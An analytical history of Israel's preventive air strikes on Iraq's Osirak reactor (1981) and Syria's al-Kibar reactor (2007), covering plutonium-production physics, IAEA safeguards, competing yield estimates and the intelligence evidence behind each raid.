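# Israel's preventive strikes on the Osirak reactor (1981) and the al-Kibar reactor (2007)

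## Nuclear reactors, nuclear weapons and the rules that applied

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq 17 kilometres southeast of Baghdad. Iraq called the reactor Tammuz 1. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed al-Kibar, a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under agreements with states, calls the Syrian site Dair Alzour. The raids destroyed both reactors before either had run.

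Israel's leaders ordered both strikes because they believed each reactor would give a hostile neighbour plutonium for bombs. How well founded that fear was depends partly on physics and partly on what international inspectors could see.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose nuclei split when neutrons strike them and release enough new neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. The two important kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a primer from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, calls the shortage of such material "the main constraining factor" for anyone trying to build a bomb.

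The uranium route begins with natural uranium, which is about 0.7 percent U-235. Nearly all the rest is U-238, which will not sustain an explosion. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight. Plants usually turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, each of which raises the share of U-235 a little, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How do countries create nuclear weapons*. Most power stations use fuel at 3.5 to 5 percent U-235. At 20 percent, uranium counts as highly enriched, and weapons normally use about 90 percent.

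Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so the second route is to make it in a reactor. When a U-235 nucleus splits, it releases several neutrons, and only one of them has to split another nucleus for the reaction to continue steadily. U-238 nuclei capture some of the others and become U-239. This decays into neptunium-239, which then decays into plutonium-239 with a half-life of about 2.4 days (Hayes 2024, *Applications of Fission*). The process occurs in any reactor with U-238 in its fuel, whatever the operator intends.

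At that stage nobody can use the plutonium, because it is still inside the spent fuel, mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste. IEER's *Fissile Material Basics* explains that extracting it requires a second facility, a reprocessing plant. Workers there dissolve the fuel and separate the plutonium with chemical solvents. This is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the radioactivity requires heavy shielding and remote handling. A plutonium programme needs uranium fuel, a reactor and a reprocessing plant. It cannot produce usable plutonium if any one of them is missing, so a raid on a single building could look worthwhile.

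### Why the type of reactor and its fuel matter

Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus too fast to split U-235 efficiently. Most reactors therefore contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, and the choice of moderator limits the choice of fuel. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to work with natural uranium, as physicists learned during the Second World War. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of reactor projects from those years, identifies graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, as the two materials that did work. A state that can obtain either one can produce plutonium from natural uranium without building an enrichment plant.

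North Korea produced plutonium at Yongbyon in a gas-cooled graphite reactor based on Magnox, a British design originally meant to produce both electricity and weapons plutonium. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, 2013) models the reactor in detail. Its core held about 50 tonnes of uranium. Once each tonne had released some 200 megawatt-days of heat, the core contained 8.8 kilograms of plutonium, or a little under 0.9 grams per megawatt-day. At that rate, a 25-megawatt reactor running 300 days a year would make between 6 and 7 kilograms a year. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms, roughly what it assumes a first plutonium bomb would take.

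The same study covers the IRT, a small Soviet-supplied research reactor at Yongbyon. Like Osirak, it used ordinary water as the moderator and enriched uranium as the fuel. Highly enriched fuel contains little U-238, so little plutonium forms in it. An operator who wants plutonium has to insert pieces of natural uranium, called targets, and let spare neutrons convert them. Christensen and colleagues estimate a yield of roughly half a kilogram from a 250-day run at 8 megawatts, or about 0.25 grams per megawatt-day. That is less than a third of the graphite reactor's rate. Osirak's planned power was five times the IRT's, and physicists still dispute how much plutonium it could have made.

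Osirak's fuel was a separate worry because France had agreed to supply uranium enriched to 93 percent, which is weapons-grade. In principle, Iraq could have tried to make a bomb from the fuel itself instead of producing plutonium.

The time fuel spends in a reactor also affects how well its plutonium suits weapons. Plutonium-239 left in place absorbs further neutrons, and some of it becomes plutonium-240, which can set off a weapon too early. Weapons-grade plutonium is more than 93 percent plutonium-239; the Union of Concerned Scientists puts the figure at about 76 percent for plutonium from ordinary power-station fuel. Weapons producers therefore take the fuel out early, which is simpler in some reactors than in others. The operator of a pressurised-water power station must shut down the reactor to refuel, whereas Canada's heavy-water CANDU reactors, as Hayes notes, take new fuel continuously.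 Power-station plutonium is still dangerous, because even a bomb that went off too early could explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of TNT, and states with advanced weapons skills can design bombs that avoid the problem.

By these measures al-Kibar was much better suited than Osirak to making plutonium. It was a graphite reactor of the Yongbyon type, with a power of about 25 megawatts. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, quoted IAEA director general Rafael Grossi calling the design "very efficient in the production of fissile material" that a state could use directly in weapons. Grossi added that "intentions cannot be judged". In August 2026 IAEA inspectors had verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal behind walls at a hidden Syrian site. Most of it was presumably meant for such a reactor.

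### What treaty members promise and what inspectors could check

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states.

The treaty's first six articles, which UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* reproduces in full, set out the bargain between the two groups. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, or to seek or receive help in making them (Article II). They also accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities (Article III). In exchange, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and may take part in the trade in nuclear equipment and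 know-how (Article IV). All members, including the nuclear-weapon states, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to own a reactor, highly enriched fuel or even separated plutonium, as long as the purpose is peaceful and the material is under safeguards. A government can therefore come close to having a bomb without breaking the treaty. It can also withdraw under Article X, which requires only three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have put the country's supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

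Under safeguards, a state declares its nuclear sites and the material at each one. Inspectors then count and measure that material, compare it with the operator's records and install cameras to monitor the site between visits. For plutonium still in spent fuel, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms within 90 days, with at least 90 percent confidence. Inspectors can report missing material, but they have no power to stop a government from taking it.

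The larger weakness in 1981 was that inspectors had very little means of checking whether a state had declared all its facilities. Christensen and colleagues distinguish between the correctness of a state's declaration and its completeness, and they wrote that, as of 2013, nobody had documented a diversion of fissile material from a safeguarded facility. Safeguards have thus done well on correctness. Completeness was harder to check in 1981 because inspectors routinely visited only the places that the state had listed. A government that built a second reactor and left it off the list ran little risk of a visit. The IAEA could in principle ask for a "special inspection" of some other place, but a government could resist. When the agency asked North Korea for such inspections in February 1993, the government announced within weeks that it would quit the treaty, though American diplomats persuaded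 it to stay for the time being.

The IAEA gained better tools only after the 1991 Gulf War, when it emerged that Iraq had run a weapons programme that ordinary safeguards had not revealed in time. The resulting Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state is free to sign or not, lets inspectors enter suspected undeclared sites and collect environmental samples, such as dust, away from declared ones. Such samples can reveal undeclared activity. North Korea told the agency in 1992 that it had reprocessed fuel once, in 1990, and obtained 90 grams of plutonium, but traces that inspectors collected in 1992 pointed to at least three rounds between 1989 and 1991.

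None of this was available to inspectors in Iraq in 1981. Syria had no Additional Protocol in 2007 either, and it still had none in September 2026, when Britain, in a statement to the IAEA's board, urged the country's new government to adopt one (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*).

### Where Iraq, Syria and Israel stood

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1970, and Osirak was a declared reactor. *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which the UN Security Council adopted twelve days after the raid, noted that Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities and that the IAEA considered them "satisfactorily applied to date". Safeguards then covered only declared sites and material, so this finding could not rule out work elsewhere. It also did not address Israel's case for the strike, which rested on a prediction of what Iraq would do once the reactor was running.

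Syria was also a member, with its own safeguards agreement, but it never declared al-Kibar. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded that the bombed building was "very likely" a reactor and that Syria should have reported it. Bashar al-Assad's government denied this until it fell in December 2024. Its successors let inspectors in, and the agency confirmed its earlier conclusion. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) states that Assad's government had concealed the reactor, a plant that made its fuel and a store for that fuel. In The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons* (2026), Grossi described the reactor as almost complete, with only the fuel still to be loaded. Syria had broken its agreement, and inspectors had not discovered the breach before Israel bombed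 the site.

Israel never joined the NPT. Its weapons programme dates from around the early 1960s and depends on a heavy-water reactor that France helped it build at Dimona, in the Negev desert. The IAEA applies no safeguards there. Experts generally agree that the programme succeeded, and the Union of Concerned Scientists counts Israel among the countries that hold fissile material for weapons. Israeli governments neither confirm nor deny having nuclear weapons, a practice scholars call nuclear opacity. They usually say that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Opacity lets Israel avoid an open clash with its allies' non-proliferation policies and puts less pressure on Arab governments to build their own bombs in response. Israel could hardly join the treaty now. Because it had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, it would have to join as a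 non-nuclear-weapon state, give up any nuclear weapons and admit inspectors to Dimona.

| Reactor | Foreign help | Moderator | Fuel | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak (Iraq) | France | Ordinary water | Uranium enriched to 93 percent | Yes |
| al-Kibar (Syria) | North Korea | Graphite | Natural uranium | None: Syria hid the reactor |
| Dimona (Israel) | France | Heavy water | Natural uranium | None: Israel is outside the NPT |

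Israel used force to stop its neighbours from getting nuclear weapons, which it was widely thought to have already. Iraq and Syria had given up the right to build such weapons by joining the NPT, while Israel had not joined, so its reactor at Dimona did not violate the treaty. Many governments still found this contrast hard to accept, and in Resolution 487 the UN Security Council called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under safeguards.

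### Preventive and pre-emptive strikes

Politicians often use "pre-emptive strike" and "preventive strike" interchangeably, but the terms have different meanings. A pre-emptive strike is meant to forestall an attack that the striking state believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt's airfields on 5 June 1967, which came after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack, which is the relevant question when judging a pre-emptive strike.

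A preventive strike is carried out when no attack is imminent, to stop a rival from gaining a capability it might use later. The Osirak raid is the standard example. In June 1981 Iraq had no bomb, and the reactor that might have helped it build one had not started up. Israel still called the raid self-defence, and announced that it would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy now known as the Begin Doctrine. The al-Kibar raid was also preventive.

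Preemptive and preventive strikes also call for different evidence. Before a preemptive strike, troop movements and intercepted orders can show that an attack is close. To justify a preventive strike, a government has to estimate how long the rival would need to build the weapon, whether it would do so, and whether anything short of bombing would stop it. Any of these estimates can be wrong, and the first can be wrong by years.

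## What Osirak could have produced and whether inspectors would have noticed

According to published estimates of its output, Osirak would have needed between about ten weeks and five years to make 5 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one sophisticated bomb. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how Iraq would have run the reactor and how much fuel France would have sold it. Both depended on a contract that the two governments kept disputing after signing it.

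### The reactor Iraq asked for and the one it got

Iraq acquired its first reactor, a small research model, from the Soviet Union in 1968. Around the end of 1974 it opened talks with France about a larger one. The political scientist Dan Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, writes that the Iraqis wanted a gas-graphite reactor, the type North Korea later used at Yongbyon. Such a reactor could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq a copy of Osiris, a light-water materials-testing reactor at Saclay, near Paris, along with a much smaller companion reactor called Isis.

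The Osiris design was rated at 70 megawatts, although Reiter notes that a heavy-water attachment would have held Iraq's copy to 40. Even that was a lot for a country that did very little materials research. Herbert Kouts, who headed the nuclear energy department at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in the weeks after the raid that the reactor was probably well beyond anything Iraq needed (*The Israeli Air Strike*, 1981). But he added that many countries buy white elephants for show, and compared the reactor to national airlines that never make a profit.

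Iraq was also buying things that a plutonium programme would need. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment, lists an Italian radiochemistry laboratory, ready in April 1978, and four more Italian facilities, including one for making reactor fuel. Portugal supplied 100 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate milled from ore. When the committee's chairman asked why Iraq might want so much, Kouts could think of no reason.

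The French government had second thoughts about the weapons-grade fuel. In the late 1970s French engineers developed a substitute called Caramel. Its uranium, which they eventually enriched to only 7 percent, could run the reactor but could not serve as the core of a bomb. France tried to write Caramel into the deal, but Iraq refused. Because the new fuel was not yet on the market, France kept to the original terms and in June 1980 delivered about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent. Six months after the raid, France decided that a rebuilt reactor would get only Caramel. There is no solid evidence on whether France would have insisted on this without the raid, but Reiter suspects it would have once Caramel was available, since François Mitterrand, who became president in May 1981, wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports.

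France had also quietly taken precautions. A secret agreement with Iraq, which became public only after the raid, gave French technicians the right to stay at the site until 1989. French officials also said they would irradiate fresh fuel before Iraq could use it, so that anyone handling it would need remote-controlled equipment. Later inventories fit that account. In November 1981 IAEA inspectors counted 39 French fuel assemblies in Iraq and found that 38 were irradiated, although Osirak had never run. However, time in the small Isis reactor would have had a similar effect. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* puts the French fuel still in Iraq in 1991 at 11.9 kilograms of lightly irradiated uranium and almost half a kilogram more.

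### Ways to misuse the reactor

Iraq's quickest way to a bomb would have been to seize the fresh fuel before it went into the reactor. Warren Donnelly, a nuclear specialist at the Congressional Research Service, analyzed this scenario in a memo that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed. Two fresh cores of 12 to 15 kilograms each would have held enough uranium for one weapon. If Iraq had already built the rest of the device, its technicians could have extracted the uranium, turned it into metal and shaped it in a few weeks to a few months.

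Iraq never had two cores' worth of French fuel. France had delivered only about half of the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold for highly enriched uranium. *Safeguards and Tamuz* (1981), by Hans Gruemm, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, therefore concluded that Iraq could not have made an explosive from this fuel. The CIA's *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs, and Options* (1979) judged that if France supplied a first load for both Osirak and Isis, Iraq might build a weapon as early as 1981, though 1983 or 1984 was more likely. Iraq could not do so without ending safeguards or conspicuously violating them.

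Making plutonium would have been slower because it required irradiating natural or depleted uranium alongside the highly enriched fuel. The simplest method would have been to fill vacant positions in the core with uranium elements. Gruemm described a more productive method, in which technicians would remove the reactor's reflector elements and spread 15 to 20 uranium elements among the fuel.

They could then have surrounded the core with a "blanket" of more uranium to catch escaping neutrons. This would have greatly increased plutonium output, but a blanket is awkward to install. Kouts estimated that it might give off as much as 10 percent of the core's heat, or 4 to 7 megawatts, and would need a cooling system that visitors would very likely see. Workers would also have had to move the irradiated uranium in heavy shielded casks to another building to separate the plutonium.

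A beam of neutrons could also have entered an experimental room below the reactor, but Gruemm estimated that it could have produced much less there than a core and blanket could. After the raid, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, described a secret chamber 40 metres underground, and later corrected the depth to 4 metres. Gruemm took this to be the vault for the control-rod machinery, where a thick concrete slab and a steel plate would have blocked the neutrons.

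### How much plutonium in a year

Reiter collected estimates of Osirak's yearly output from the CIA, Iraq, France, Israel and Jeremy Tamsett, who defended the raid as a success in a 2004 article. The table adds the CIA's higher estimate for a reactor with a blanket. For each estimate, it gives the years needed to produce 5 kilograms, enough for a sophisticated bomb, and 15 kilograms, Donnelly's figure for a simpler one.

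| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg | Time to make 15 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, uranium in the core only | 1 kg | 5 years | 15 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months | 22.5 months |
| CIA, with a blanket | 10 kg | 6 months | 18 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks | 7 months |

These times assume a reactor that is already running well. They leave out reprocessing and the work of building a weapon.

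The CIA's two figures differ tenfold for the same reactor, so plutonium output depends most on how the uranium is arranged. Donnelly's memo shows a similar gap. If Iraq had run Osirak as an ordinary research reactor and avoided detection, he guessed that it might have obtained 1 kilogram of plutonium a year and needed 10 to 30 years to get a bomb. If Iraq had run the reactor only to make plutonium, the likely yield was 6 to 10 kilograms a year, and at most 20. Reiter repeats the 10-to-30-year figure without the second case and mentions the CIA's 10 kilograms only in a note, which makes Osirak look less productive than his sources do.

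Others who assumed an all-out effort reached similar estimates. In the State Department's "high case", the reactor ran 300 days a year with natural uranium both in and around the core and produced 5 to 10 kilograms of plutonium. Gruemm's upper limit was one or two "significant quantities", or 8 to 16 kilograms.

A rough calculation shows which of these numbers are plausible. A reactor splits about 1.05 grams of U-235 per megawatt-day of heat, so Osirak would have split about 12.6 kilograms in 300 days at 40 megawatts. In a second memo, Donnelly supposed that natural uranium would capture one neutron for every two fissions, or about half a kilogram of plutonium for each kilogram of uranium split. That gives roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium a year at 40 megawatts and 11 at 70. Christensen and colleagues estimated a lower rate for North Korea's IRT, a quarter of a gram per megawatt-day, which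 would give 3 kilograms at 40 megawatts, between the Iraqi and French estimates.

Tamsett's figure of 25 kilograms fails this test. At 40 megawatts, even if the reactor ran every day of the year, the uranium would have had to capture 1.6 neutrons per fission. Each fission releases about 2.4 neutrons, and one of them has to keep the reaction going, so only 1.4 are left before any losses. At 70 megawatts, 25 kilograms is theoretically possible, but the capture rate would have to be nearly twice what Donnelly assumed. Israel's figure of 8 kilograms is somewhat high for a reactor running at 40 megawatts and ordinary for one at 70.

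An all-out effort would have needed between six months and two years of steady running to make 5 kilograms of plutonium. Whether Iraq could have kept it up that long depended on the people at the site and on the French fuel supply.

### Whether anyone would have noticed

According to Reiter, making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required some 1,200 movements of uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool. Each rod was about a metre long, weighed up to 20 kilograms and would have been highly radioactive after use. The State Department's scenario implies fewer movements, about one a day, because it involved 150 to 200 elements a year, each inserted and removed once. It would also have required altered fuel patterns and false operating records.

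French technicians would have been on site throughout, filing daily reports. Kouts thought they would be much harder to evade than inspectors who came a few times a year. Even if Iraq had barred the French from the Italian laboratories, he said, they could have looked out for heavy casks and for odd readings on the control-room recorders. Gruemm expected the French to run the reactor for some time before handing it over. The IAEA planned to inspect every two weeks after more fuel arrived, and later perhaps to visit less often and supplement the visits with tamper-proof cameras.

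The fuel supply was a tighter constraint, because it did not depend on anyone spotting the uranium in the pool. Donnelly assumed that operators would replace fuel after it had used up about 30 percent of its U-235. On his figures, a 12-kilogram core would have yielded about 1.7 kilograms of plutonium, so Iraq would have needed three cores for a bomb containing 5 kilograms. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* says that a year of maximum production would have required six core loads instead of the normal three or four, and that France could not have failed to notice. France could have stopped deliveries at any point, and Iraq could not make the fuel itself.

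Caramel fuel would have made less difference than Reiter suggests. He argues that it was poorly suited to plutonium production, but the CIA's figures of 1 and 10 kilograms of plutonium come from a discussion of a rebuilt Osirak, which the agency expected to run on less enriched fuel. Such fuel would have removed the danger that Iraq might seize weapons-grade uranium, but operators could still have produced plutonium by putting natural uranium in or around the core.

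#### Richter's objections

The best-known critic of these assurances was Roger Richter, an American who had worked for two years in the IAEA section that covered Iraq. He resigned on 16 June 1981 to testify to the Senate. He had never been to Iraq, because governments could refuse individual inspectors and only Soviet and Hungarian ones had visited since 1976. Richter believed Osirak could make 17 to 24 kilograms of plutonium a year, which is even less physically plausible than Israel's figure, but his criticism of the inspections does not depend on that estimate.

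Richter told the senators that inspectors would come only three times a year and would have to give several weeks' notice. He said the Iraqis could remove hidden uranium from the reactor within days, so an inspector would find nothing wrong. Gruemm replied that two or three visits a year were enough while the reactor was idle and the site held too little fuel for a bomb, and that the IAEA had always planned to visit more often once that changed. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee also printed an unsigned rebuttal, apparently by American officials who had checked it with the IAEA. According to the rebuttal, Iraq's safeguards agreement allowed up to 50 inspector-days a year at each French reactor, including some unannounced visits.

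Richter also described a gap in the rules. Yellowcake was exempt from normal safeguards, and the Italian laboratories would be too, as long as Iraq did not declare any nuclear material in them. Iraq could turn the yellowcake into uranium elements, irradiate them in Osirak, extract the plutonium in the laboratories and report none of it. Gruemm answered that the laboratories would come under safeguards as soon as nuclear material entered them. This answer is poor because it relies on Iraq to report the material, and Richter's scenario assumed that Iraq would lie. Gruemm's better answer was that the laboratories were useless without plutonium, which only Osirak could supply, so inspectors mainly had to watch one open pool of water in which any large change would be visible.

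The dispute over cameras was partly about future inspections, because the IAEA and Iraq had not yet settled the detailed inspection plan when Israel attacked. Richter said that the IAEA did not use cameras at large test reactors, and that film from a research reactor would be hard to interpret because staff are always moving samples in and out. The State Department replied that the IAEA did use cameras at some research reactors, and that hundreds of uranium elements would not look like ordinary research. But even according to the unsigned rebuttal, the checks made so far were "not sufficient" to catch secret plutonium production in a working reactor. Gruemm wrote that Iraq was willing to accept any arrangement that did not single it out, but the attack came before anyone could test this.

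Some IAEA staff shared Richter's doubts. Senator Alan Cranston, who had suggested Richter as a witness, cited internal agency documents and said there was a "significant possibility, indeed probability" that inspectors would miss plutonium production (JTA, *Cranston Presents IAEA Documents*). The State Department dismissed the documents as the preliminary views of a few individuals.

Senator Paul Sarbanes pointed out that the secret agreement on French technicians could not have reassured Israel or anyone else who did not know it existed. Richter asked why France would hide an arrangement that could only have calmed people down, and none of the witnesses had an answer. Although the French presence is now good evidence that Osirak was under control, it gives less reason to blame outsiders for thinking otherwise in 1981.

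#### The suspension of inspections in 1980

In September 1980, at the start of the Iran–Iraq War, aircraft attacked the nuclear centre and did little damage. Iraq then refused inspectors access for several months, saying the site was unsafe. When the inspectors returned in January 1981, they worked at night under a blackout, using strong flashlights in rooms with uncovered windows, and identified all the fuel.

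The months without inspections worried critics because Iraq could have used the war as an excuse to block inspections again, and cameras are useless in a blackout. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on in 1980 with access to the fuel, and that Iraq could not have run the reactor without foreign staff. Both points are sound but limited. The fuel was still not enough for a bomb and the reactor was not running, so the gap in inspections was only a mild test of the safeguards.

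Detection alone would not have stopped Iraq either. Gruemm quoted the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman, who accepted that safeguards worked while a state respected them but objected that the state could leave the NPT. Gruemm conceded this and wrote that the main deterrent was the punishment a state expected after detection. He asked whether the Security Council's sanctions were as effective as the IAEA's inspections.

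If Iraq had expelled everyone, it would have lost further French fuel deliveries but kept the fuel already in the country. One core could have given it less than 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium if left unused. Neither was enough for a bomb by the IAEA's measure. A second or third core stored at the site would have changed this, so the schedule of French deliveries mattered more than the number of inspections. Imad Khadduri, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, made the same point about fuel in his memoirs and called the idea of secretly making plutonium at Osirak "delusional".

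### What Saddam Hussein wanted

Reiter thinks that Osirak was a poor source of plutonium but that Iraq bought it as part of an effort to get a bomb. Iraqi officials had begun to consider nuclear weapons as early as 1971 because they feared Israel's. On 8 September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the French purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Late in 1979 Iraqi scientists calculated how much plutonium the reactor could make, which is the source of the 2-kilogram estimate. One of them, Mahdi Obeidi, later wrote of "a mismatch between idea and reality" and doubted that the reactor could have made fissile material quickly.

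Evidence of a formal order is thinner. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam, by then president, told his scientists to break Iraq's treaty commitments and build a weapon. His source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who left Iraq. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal called Hamza a "professional liar", and the former weapons inspector David Albright concluded that Hamza had started to exaggerate. Former American officials, including the ex-CIA director James Woolsey, defended him. Hamza has also changed his account of Osirak. In 1998 he and Albright wrote that the Iraqis believed they could evade inspections there, but in 2003 he said that cheating with the reactor had been difficult.

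In their 1979 memorandum, CIA analysts found no hard evidence that Iraq had decided to acquire nuclear weapons, but judged that it had at least decided to put itself in a position to build them. They based this on Iraq's security fears, regional ambitions, stated wish to match Israel and technology purchases. They named Saddam, who chaired Iraq's atomic energy commission, as the key figure in nuclear policy. They thought he would take conspicuous shortcuts, such as seizing the French fuel, only as a last resort, and that Iraq was unlikely to try to build a weapon before the late 1980s.

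*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) goes further, concluding from new Iraqi sources that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the raid and that the attack triggered one. This is hard to reconcile with Hamza's story of an order in 1979, but it fits the CIA's view that the government wanted the option of a bomb and had not yet organised the work of making one. It also fits the imprisonment of Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from 1979 until after the raid, since a leader who wanted a bomb quickly would have had good reason to release him.

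Saddam may also have been planning a heavy-water reactor before the bombing. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq had by then drawn up plans for one of 20 to 40 megawatts and bought some minor items for it. Such a reactor would have run on natural uranium, so France could not have shut it down by withholding fuel. Reiter, however, places the start of the project after the raid, which matches what Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors.

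## How the Syrian reactor was identified

Syria never declared the building at al-Kibar, so foreign intelligence services first had to work out what it was. In the case of Osirak, everyone agreed that it was a reactor, and the dispute was about what Iraq would do with it.

Most of what is publicly known about the American side of this work comes from a briefing that unnamed intelligence and administration officials gave reporters on 24 April 2008, seven and a half months after the raid. The transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), gives the evidence roughly in the order it arrived.

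### Suspicions without a location

In 2001 American agencies began to learn of contacts between senior Syrian officials and North Koreans who worked in the nuclear field. When analysts went back through older material they had not understood, they concluded that the contacts had probably begun by 1997, under Bashar al-Assad's father, Hafez. By 2003 they judged that the two countries were probably cooperating on something nuclear, but did not know what or where.

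In 2005 new information pointed to the province of Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. Analysts searched satellite images of the area and found a large, plain building near the Euphrates. Its exterior was already finished, and it had none of the heavy power supply, ventilation or cooling equipment that would normally help them recognise a reactor.

Israel knew even less. Amos Yadlin, then head of Israeli military intelligence, rated Israel's knowledge in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100", according to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026). Israel learned much more when it obtained photographs from inside the building. In the best-known account, by the writer David Makovsky, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman in early March 2007 while he was at an IAEA board meeting. Othman headed Syria's atomic energy commission. The agents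 copied the contents of his computer in less than an hour, and the head of Mossad took the results to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on 8 March.

Michael Bar-Zohar and Nissim Mishal give a different account, in which agents planted spyware on a Syrian official's laptop in a London hotel in July 2007. There may have been two operations, but only Makovsky's date fits American officials' statement that the decisive photographs arrived in the spring. The officials would not say who had supplied the photographs.

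### What the photographs showed

Analysts had dozens of photographs taken with hand-held cameras at different stages of construction. Because the photographs could have shown a reactor elsewhere, analysts compared them with satellite images of the site. The windows, doors and holes in the walls all matched. They also traced a ventilation duct from a space beside the reactor to the window where it came out, and found the same duct in the satellite images.

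In a gas-cooled graphite reactor, the fuel sits in channels that run through a large block of graphite. Carbon dioxide flows through the channels and carries the heat to water-cooled heat exchangers. The photographs showed parts of such a reactor. One showed a steel liner wrapped in small water pipes, which would protect the surrounding concrete from heat and radiation. Another showed the liner inside a reinforced-concrete vessel. A third showed the top of the vessel, with rows of vertical tubes for control rods and refuelling, arranged much like those at Yongbyon. The officials said that only North Korea had built a reactor of this type in the previous 35 years.

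The early pictures also showed why the satellite images had revealed so little. The building at first had the same profile as the one at Yongbyon, but the builders then added thin walls and a light roof that made it look like a plain box. It stood in a canyon, and an earth bank blocked the view from the canyon floor.

The builders could not disguise the cooling system as easily. A reactor of this size gives off about 25 megawatts of heat, and al-Kibar had no turbines to use it, so nearly all the heat would have had to go into the Euphrates. Pipes ran from a pump house on the river up the canyon to an underground tank, and a separate pipe led back to the river. Workers finished the external parts of this system in early August 2007. After that, analysts could see nothing left for Syria to build. They thought the reactor could start at any time, although weeks or months of testing would probably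 come first.

The officials also described how they had ruled out other explanations. The building had no power lines or switching equipment, so it was not a nuclear power station. An oil-fired power station would have needed fuel tanks and turbines, and an irrigation works would have needed pipes leading away from the site. Syria already had facilities better suited to research.

### How sure the Americans were

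American intelligence agencies gave President George W. Bush four conclusions about al-Kibar, and intelligence officials told reporters how confident they had been in each. Bush decided against an American strike.

| Conclusion | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a reactor | High | Interior photographs that matched satellite images |
| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade | High | Visits, purchases and contacts between officials |
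| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium before the raid, higher afterwards | The design, a cargo in 2006, and North Korean visits |
| The reactor was part of a weapons programme | Low | No other plausible use for the plutonium |

The officials said they believed all four. "Low" meant that they had little direct evidence for the last conclusion and had to rely on inference. They had found a reactor but nothing else that a plutonium bomb requires. They told reporters there was no reprocessing plant in the al-Kibar area and declined to say whether Syria was building one elsewhere. One conceded that the project "makes no sense without that". When a reporter asked where the uranium would come from, they had nothing to share.

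They inferred by elimination that Syria wanted plutonium for bombs, since it had taken on great expense and political risk for a reactor that could do little except make plutonium. This is a good argument about Syria's purpose, but it doesn't show how close Syria was to a weapon. Chaim Braun of Stanford University, writing in Nuclear Engineering International in 2011, thought that Syria would have needed several more decades to develop reprocessing, a weapon design and a means of delivery. He gave no calculation for this, and help from North Korea, which had its own reprocessing plant, could have shortened the time considerably.

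#### North Korea's part

The most vivid evidence of North Korean involvement was a photograph of Othman beside Chon Chibu, who ran the plant that made reactor fuel at Yongbyon. The picture was undated, but a car behind the two men had Syrian number plates. None of the photographs the officials presented showed North Koreans at the reactor.

The rest of the case came from movements of people and goods. Senior staff from Yongbyon visited Syria several times before construction began in 2001. In 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed Syrian site, and North Korea was looking for a component for a gas-cooled reactor that analysts thought was meant for Syria. A North Korean nuclear organisation was reportedly involved in a shipment in 2006, probably to al-Kibar. Soon after the raid a high-level North Korean delegation met officials from the Syrian programme, and North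 Korean advisers probably helped to assess the damage. These contacts made the officials more confident after the raid.

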